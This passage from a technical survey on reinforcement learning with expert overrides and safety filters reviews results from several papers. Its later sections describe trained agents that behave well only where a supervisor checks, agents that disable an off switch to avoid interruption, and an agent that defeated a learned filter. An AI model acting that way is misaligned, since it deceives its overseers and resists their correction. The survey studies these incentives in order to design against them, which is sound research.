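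The expert's learned share also adapted to the expert's quality. In one test, the expert was a planner that used a model of a cart and pole to balance the pole. The share reached zero after 9.8 million steps when the model was exact, but after only 2.2 million when the model's masses were a tenth of their true values. Without the penalty for using the expert, the share never reached zero on 13 of the 25 motion-control tasks.

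An expert that always fails can still be useful. In a test on a slippery frozen lake full of holes, the expert followed the shortest path, passed too close to the holes and never reached the goal. The policy trained with it learned to stay away from the holes and reached the goal in 98.5% of runs. Training without an expert never succeeded, and the next-best method that used the expert succeeded in 28% of runs.

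### Gates based on a critic's scores

*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares five ways of using an expert under the same conditions. Two use a gate, which scores the policy's action and the expert's action at every step and picks one. The paper treats the form of the gate and the scoring rule as separate choices. An argmax gate always picks the action with the higher score, while a softmax gate is only more likely to pick it.

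Their own method, EDGE, uses a softmax gate. It trains several critics and gives each action a cautious score,

$$S(a)=\min_n Q_n(a)-\kappa\big(\max_n Q_n(a)-\min_n Q_n(a)\big),$$

where $Q_n(a)$ is critic $n$'s estimate of the return and κ sets the penalty for disagreement. The system carries out the expert's action with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(a_{\text{expert}})-S(a_{\text{policy}}))/\tau}}.$$

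This is the logistic curve LOMAR uses for its follow probability, with the difference between two scores replacing the switching margin. Suppose two critics value the expert's action at 9 and 10 and the policy's at 7 and 12. The averages are equal, but the critics disagree more about the policy's action, so with κ = 1 the expert's action scores 8 and the policy's scores 2. At a temperature τ of 6, EDGE follows the expert 73% of the time, whereas an argmax gate would always follow it.

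Berthelot and colleagues argue that an argmax gate creates a "critic blind spot". The system never tries the policy's action where the expert's action scores higher, so a wrong estimate of the policy's action can persist. This resembles the gridlock behind a hard switch. A softmax gate keeps trying both actions. In the example, the policy acts at least 27% of the time if the expert's score never leads by more than 6.

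To separate the two choices, they trained four versions on a simulated aircraft task for 300,000 steps, with 50 runs of each. The plain score is the lowest of the critics' estimates, which corresponds to κ = 0.

| | Argmax gate | Softmax gate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 2,293 | 6,109 |
| Cautious score | 5,468 | 6,230 |

Either change alone gives most of the improvement. With the cautious score, the softmax gate adds only 762, which Berthelot and colleagues think could plausibly be noise. On two other tasks, the four versions barely differ.

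### The full comparison

The benchmark used SAC, a standard critic-based algorithm, as the learner for all five methods:

- IBRL uses an argmax gate and also uses the expert's action when training the critic.
- JSRL with a curriculum lets the expert start each run, for a shrinking period.
- JSRL with a warm start gives the expert the first part of training and the policy the rest.
- Residual SAC adds a limited learned correction to the expert's action.
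- EDGE uses the softmax gate with cautious scores.

On the four tasks, the expert's return was about 50% of the best learned result for flying an aircraft in a circle, 98% for controlling the levels in four connected water tanks, 80% for heating a glass furnace and 36% for making a simulated cheetah run. The table shows returns after a million steps, averaged over the middle half of 100 training runs (50 for the cheetah).

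| Task | Expert alone | SAC without an expert | IBRL | JSRL, curriculum | JSRL, warm start | Residual SAC | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4,766 | −6,099 | 9,536 | 9,291 | 9,651 | 3,211 | 9,409 |
| Tanks | 246 | 243.1 | 239.4 | 239.0 | 237.2 | 250.4 | 242.7 |
| Furnace | 4,315 | 5,406 | 5,413 | 5,405 | 5,409 | 5,424 | 5,416 |
| Cheetah | 291 | 666.9 | 813.5 | 817.5 | 773.5 | 738.8 | 751.2 |

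EDGE was not the best method on any task, and no other method was best on all of them. On the aircraft task, EDGE's early advantage over the argmax gate had disappeared by a million steps, when IBRL earned slightly more reward. Residual SAC did worse than the expert there because its limited correction could not make up for the expert's errors. On the tanks, where the expert was already close to the best result, the same limit kept residual SAC from doing harm.

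On the tanks, IBRL did slightly worse than plain SAC, which Berthelot and colleagues attribute to the blind spot. A directional test supports the difference (p = 0.031). But both JSRL versions, which don't use an argmax gate, trailed SAC by slightly more, so the blind spot can't be the whole explanation. IBRL didn't trail SAC on the furnace. The paper also states that no method beat the expert on the tanks or the furnace, but by its own figures, even plain SAC earned 25% more than the expert on the furnace.

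From these results, the paper derives a rule for choosing a method based on the expert's quality relative to the return of a policy trained without an expert.

| Situation | Recommended | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Expert at 90% or more, and failures don't end a run | Residual SAC | IBRL |
| Expert at 60% or less, and failures don't end a run | IBRL or JSRL with a curriculum | Residual SAC |
| Failures can end a run | JSRL with a curriculum or EDGE | Residual SAC |
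| Expert badly tuned during training | JSRL with a curriculum or EDGE | JSRL with a warm start |
| Noise or bias likely in deployment | Residual SAC | None named |

The rule comes from the same four tasks that it explains, so it still needs testing on others. The method recommended for a badly tuned expert can also still perform poorly. With such an expert on the aircraft task, EDGE fell to −4,745, which was better than the JSRL warm start's −6,590 but far below what the well-tuned expert earned alone.

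### Handing over control for good

Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, assume that the expert reaches a goal reliably but inefficiently. The learned policy acts if the critic's value for its action beats the best value so far in the run by a small margin (0.01 in the experiments), or if a random draw succeeds, which happens with probability $p\,d^{\,k}$ at step $k$ of the run. Otherwise, the expert acts.

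For a simulated underwater vehicle, training started with $p=0.8$ and $d=0.995$. With these values, the policy had an 80% chance of control at the start of a run, but only a 6.5% chance after 500 steps, so the expert controlled most of the later steps. In a run of 1,500 steps, the policy had control for about 160. A schedule raised $p$ and $d$ to 1 over the first 2.7 million of 3 million training steps, and the policy trained without the expert for the last 300,000.

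If $d$ is below 1, the policy can take over only finitely often, even in an endless run. The expected number of successful draws is at most $p/(1-d)$, and the critic's value has an upper limit, so it can't keep rising. The expert eventually has control for good, so the system reaches the goal whenever the expert would.

That argument no longer applies after the handover. Bolychev and colleagues instead bound the loss by comparing the paths the system takes with and without the expert. Suppose the system with the expert settles within a certain distance of the goal in 99% of runs, and the largest gap between the two paths averages 0.02. The gap can exceed 0.2 in at most 10% of runs, so the policy alone settles within that distance plus 0.2 in at least 89% of runs.

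They tested the method on the underwater vehicle, which had to avoid a contaminated zone, and on a robot that had to collect a treasure before reaching its goal. The results below come from the last 300,000 steps of training with TD3, another critic-based algorithm.

| | Vehicle reached goal | Robot reached goal | Robot collected treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Agency transfer | 99% | 94% | 99.8% |
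| Residual TD3 | 96% | 76% | 99.3% |
| TD3 without an expert | 76% | 32% | 99.9% |

The policy learned to collect the treasure, which the expert ignored, and the robot strayed much less far into the contaminated zone than it did under the expert. But the policy was less reliable than the expert, which always reached the goal. With SAC as the base algorithm, the robot reached the goal only 85% of the time. Removing the expert earlier or giving the policy too much control at the start made the robot less reliable.

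### Temporary and permanent experts

The intended deployment determines where the follow probability should end.

| Method | What sets the odds during training | Where the follow probability ends | Expert in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | A trained network, then a fade-out | 1 everywhere | No |
| Affinita and colleagues | A learned share | 1 everywhere | No |
| Bolychev and colleagues | Rises in the critic's value, plus a timetable | 1 everywhere | No |
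| EDGE | The critics' scores | Wherever the scores leave it | The algorithm has no step that removes it |
| LOMAR | The switching margin and temperature | 1 for positive margins, 0 for negative ones | Yes |

If the expert will be absent, the policy must learn to handle every situation itself, including those the expert used to handle. The follow probability should therefore reach 1 early enough to leave time for the policy to train without the expert.

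Training should not drive the follow probability to 1 everywhere if the expert will remain under a fixed rule. Suppose LOMAR used the learned share λ instead of its soft switch. In the two-item example at ρ = 0.6, giving the first arrival to item B can return 7, compared with 4 for the expert's choice. Where choices like this earn more on average, the policy's blocks earn more and the expert's share falls to zero. Training then ends with the policy acting alone, as in DRL-OS, but the deployed switch still rejects B, so training and deployment again differ. LOMAR's soft switch has to keep the expert in control where the margin is negative, even if the policy's proposal would earn more on average.

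An expert can also be permanent without being used in training. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes CALF-Wrapper, which adds a fallback controller to an already trained policy. At each step, it chooses between them using a fixed critic and a random draw. This corresponds to DRL-OS. Choo and colleagues also describe LOMAR as a pre-trained model with a switching mechanism, but their description omits its switching-aware training.

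CALF-Wrapper can keep its random draw in deployment because its guarantee is to eventually reach a goal and stay there, and the fallback can still reach the goal after a bad step. In LOMAR's version of matching, a bad choice can use up an item permanently, so the deployed switch can't rely on a random draw.

### What the benchmark implies for LOMAR's softmax

The benchmark supports part of the case for LOMAR's soft switch, that a random gate keeps supplying information about actions a hard gate would reject. It doesn't test a gate based on a safety margin, a falling temperature or a hard switch in deployment. Its tasks all have continuous actions and its learner uses critics, whereas LOMAR chooses each action from a list and trains with REINFORCE.

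EDGE's scores estimate which action will earn more, while LOMAR's margin measures whether a proposal would keep the guarantee. In the two-item example, if EDGE's critic had learned the returns of 7 and 4, EDGE would follow the policy's proposal of B 95% of the time at a temperature of 1. LOMAR's soft switch would follow it 5.7% of the time. Lowering the temperature would move EDGE's figure towards 100% and LOMAR's towards zero.

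Scaling LOMAR's temperature to the size of individual rewards may not be enough. EDGE's tuned temperatures stayed constant during training but ranged from 0.17 for the cheetah to 8.51 for the aircraft, although the reward per step was at most 1 in all four tasks.

The strong result for the argmax gate with cautious scores may not carry over to a hard gate in LOMAR. A critic's scores change during training, so an action that loses to the expert at first may win later. LOMAR's margin involves no learned estimate, so if the same proposal comes up again with the same records, a hard switch will reject it again, however much the policy has learned in between.

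## How being overridden changes what a policy learns

A policy trained behind a switch is trained only to maximize the combined system's reward, which does not require the policy to perform well alone. Li and colleagues accept this for LOMAR. When they compared the combined system's reward with the reward its policy would get alone, they used only DRL-OS, because a policy trained with ρ above zero "does not necessarily perform well on its own".

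### A bad proposal that earns a good reward

Suppose a policy can propose a safe action that earns 5 or a risky one that would lose 20. The switch always replaces the risky action with the expert's, which earns 6 and which the policy can't perform itself. If the policy proposes the risky action with probability $p$, the combined system earns $5+p$ on average, so training pushes $p$ towards 1. Without the switch, the average would be $5-25p$, and training would push $p$ towards 0.

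The trained policy achieves the best result available to the combined system because its risky proposal triggers the switch to the expert. This becomes a problem when the switch or the expert changes.

| Situation after training | Risky proposal earns | Safe action earns |
|---|---|---|
| Same switch and expert | 6 | 5 |
| Weaker expert, whose action earns 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Looser switch that accepts one risky proposal in ten | 3.4 on average | 5 |
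| No expert | −20 | 5 |

If the policy could perform the expert's action itself, proposing that action and proposing the risky one would both earn 6 with the switch in place. Training would then not favor the expert's action, which is safe even without the switch.

### Modified-action Markov decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a general theory of such cases. They start with a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for how actions change the state. They add a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that the system carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when the learned policy (not the expert) is $\pi$. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

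If nothing interferes, $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ is simply $\pi(a\mid s)$. For a hard switch with expert action $e$, it is

$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s)=A(a)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\mathbb{1}[a=e]\sum_b\big(1-A(b)\big)\,\pi(b\mid s),$$

where $A(a)$ is 1 if the switch accepts $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. The expert's action collects the probability of every rejected proposal. LOMAR's mixed distribution is another function of this type. The theory also covers faulty motors, exploration noise and supervisors who inspect a whole policy before letting it act.

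In an ordinary Markov decision process, the usual learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that this is no longer true when something modifies the actions. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action, but they make different assumptions about what that next action is. Sarsa has two versions here, because the action the policy chooses may differ from the one the system carries out. Evolution strategies try out variations of the policy and keep those with higher total rewards, without estimating action values.

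| Algorithm | Next action assumed | Override of the current action | Later overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimated value | Ignored | Ignored |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the policy | Ignored | Ignored |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one the system carried out | Ignored | Taken into account |
| Evolution strategies | None | Taken into account | Taken into account |

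Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nothing modified its actions. But the proof requires the system to keep carrying out every action in every state, and a hard switch prevents this. In the example, the system never carries out the risky action, so Q-learning never updates its estimate of that action's value. If the estimate started at 10, Q-learning would keep proposing the risky action indefinitely.

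### Oversight, an off switch and a bottle of whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in a small environment with a supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, though the environment sends it to the other place 10% of the time. It can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing it properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, for a reward of −3.

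The learned behavior was the same in all 100 training runs of each algorithm. The last column follows from the rewards above.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

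A policy that chose reality and always completed the task would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies produced a policy that got more by behaving well only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their repeated attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Two other tests show that ignoring modifications can also be a mistake. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the off switch but avoided the whisky.

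The designer can sometimes choose between these behaviors by changing which action the program records. Q-learning ignores the modification if it records the action the system carried out. If it records the action the policy proposed, the modification becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning adapts to it. In the risky-proposal example, recording proposals would give the risky one a value of 6 and make it the preferred choice.

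### Safe interruptibility

Sometimes a policy should learn as if nobody would ever override it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and takes it indoors. Half of its attempts to carry a box therefore earn nothing, so the average reward for carrying falls to 0.5 and the robot learns to stay inside. The person only meant to protect the robot from rain, but the shutdowns also taught it that carrying boxes is less valuable.

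Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't stop it from learning what would be optimal without them. In their model, the system carries out action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a)+(1-\theta_t I)\,\pi(a).$$

Here $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi_{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that takes over during an interruption. $I$ is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is a cap that rises towards 1 during training. The formula has the same form as LOMAR's mixed distribution, with $\theta_t I$ in place of the expert's probability $1-q$.

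The cap starts below 1 for the same reason that LOMAR starts with a soft switch. One permitted schedule sets the cap to $1-1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state, which gives 0.9 on the 100th visit and 0.99 on the 10,000th.

They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under such a schedule and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from the policy instead of the action carried out, as in Virtual Sarsa. They leave open whether policy-search methods such as REINFORCE, which LOMAR uses, can also be made safely interruptible.

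### Where LOMAR fits

LOMAR's objective puts it in the same group as evolution strategies, but its gradient does not reflect the override of the current choice, because the same follow probability multiplies every option at an arrival. The gradient reflects later overrides through the returns, as in Empirical Sarsa.

In the risky-proposal example, LOMAR's published gradient would compare −20 with 5 and favor the safe action at every temperature. The modified version, which has a separate follow probability for each option, would also adapt to the current override. If the risky proposal goes ahead with probability $q$, it earns $6-26q$ on average. Assuming that the safe action always goes ahead and earns 5, the risky proposal is better when $q$ is below 1/26, or about 3.8%. With a margin of −2.8, this happens at temperatures below about 0.87. As the temperature falls past that point, training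 would switch from discouraging the risky proposal to rewarding it.

LOMAR's policy can still come to depend on the expert. It may steer towards situations it handles badly if the expert will take over there and earn a good reward. It may also stay bad at decisions the expert always makes for it, because the gradient at those arrivals shrinks towards zero as the temperature falls.

The policy can also gain more freedom from the switch by earning reward early or leaving capacity unused. Langlois and Everitt would call this an adversarial state incentive, meaning a reason to seek states where modifications interfere less. It is harmless in LOMAR because the switch measures the actual rewards and matches that the guarantee depends on, so a policy can satisfy the switch only by keeping the guarantee. A supervisor who relies on a simulation is easier to fool, as is a filter learned from examples.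 Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent found inputs that defeated a learned filter.

### When a policy should adapt

Adapting to an override makes sense when the override is a permanent part of the system and its rule won't change. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which uses causal graphs to analyze the same kind of decision problem, notes that ignoring how overrides work is generally suboptimal. The theorem by Oh and colleagues on safety filters also supports adapting, but it gives no guarantee for the policy without the filter.

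It is better for training to ignore overrides when they will stop afterward, or when they express a human judgment the policy should not try to influence. For example, an engineer who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car during training does not want the car to rely on engineers taking over, or to learn to avoid roads where they intervene.

LOMAR belongs in the first group as long as the operator keeps the same expert and robustness level. Changing either one changes which proposals the switch accepts, and the film tests showed small losses when a policy trained with a strict switch was run with a looser one.

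### How much trained policies rely on a safeguard

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy trained behind a filter may come to rely on it. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles while a filter corrected any action that could lead to a collision. The robots never collided in training. Without the filter, robots trained with SAC all reached their goals but collided in 98.3% of test runs.

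SAC had learned from the proposed actions, with the filter as part of the environment. A different algorithm, which learned only from the actions carried out, had collisions in 8.0% of runs. This fits the theory's prediction about what the program records, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the collisions to a critic that overvalued unsafe proposals, because the filter had hidden their consequences, and to training data that contained no near-collisions. With sixteen robots and two obstacles, both algorithms had a collision in every run.

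These tests didn't include a policy trained without a filter, so they don't show how many of the collisions came from relying on the filter. The CBF-RL comparison did include one, and it found that training with a filter lowered the success rate once the filter was off.

### Charging for each override

A penalty for each override can remove the reason to rely on the expert. In the risky-proposal example, a penalty of $c$ reduces the reward for the risky proposal to $6-c$, so any penalty above 1 makes the safe action better. The penalty has to exceed what the expert adds, which may vary between situations.

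A high penalty for being overridden can also discourage useful proposals. Suppose a bold proposal passes 80% of the time and earns 8, and the expert takes over the other 20% of the time and earns 6. The average is 7.6, above the safe action's 5. If the policy can't tell in advance when the switch will reject the proposal, a penalty of 15 per override lowers the average to 4.6, and the policy learns to choose the safe action instead. This could happen in LOMAR, whose policy doesn't see all the information that the switch uses.

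Gadipudi and colleagues found a severe case of this. They trained the same three robots with SAC and added the two reward terms from Yang and colleagues' CBF-RL. One term penalizes the filter's corrections, and the other penalizes proposals that approach an obstacle or another robot too fast. With the filter off, the added terms cut collisions from 98.3% to 44.0% of runs, but they also cut the share of robots that reached their goals from 100% to 11.4%. With the filter on, at most 13% reached their goals. The paper's explanation is that every route through a crowded crossing comes close to something, so the robots learned to avoid every route.

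The penalty worked much better with a single robot, which reached its goal 99% of the time and collided in 2.7% of runs. The result in the crowded setting may also depend on the penalty's weight. Gadipudi and colleagues tried three weights and kept the largest because it gave the fewest collisions, so a smaller weight might have let more robots reach their goals. Markgraf and colleagues also saw performance fall slightly with penalties on a navigation task, where the best route passed close to obstacles.

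When the override comes from a person, a penalty in the reward also gives the policy an incentive to prevent future overrides, including by disabling an off switch, contrary to safe interruptibility. Markgraf and colleagues also tried penalizing the distance between the proposed and corrected actions directly in the training loss. That penalty affects only the current proposal and doesn't carry the incentive back to earlier steps.

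### Teaching the policy what the safeguard does

To remedy this, Gadipudi and colleagues train the policy to imitate the filter. They invent states in which robots are about to collide, compute the filter's correction for each, and train the policy to produce the corrected action. Because the states are invented, no robot has to enter a dangerous one. They combine this with learning from the actions carried out in ordinary training.

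On the three-robot task, the policies had no collisions without the filter, and 93.4% of robots reached their goals. The filter itself got only about 95% of robots to their goals. Reducing the weight on imitation to a fifth raised the policies' success rate to 97.9%, but the share of sixteen-robot test runs with collisions rose from 7% to 36%. Without the filter, 17 of 18 flights with three or five small drones ended without contact.

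In the risky-proposal example, imitating the expert would help only if the policy could learn to perform the expert's action. In matching, the policy can already choose any available item, but imitating a greedy expert would remove the reason for having a learned policy. LOMAR also keeps its expert in deployment, so its policy doesn't need to be safe on its own. If the operator changes the expert or the robustness level, retraining the policy is a simpler remedy than imitation.
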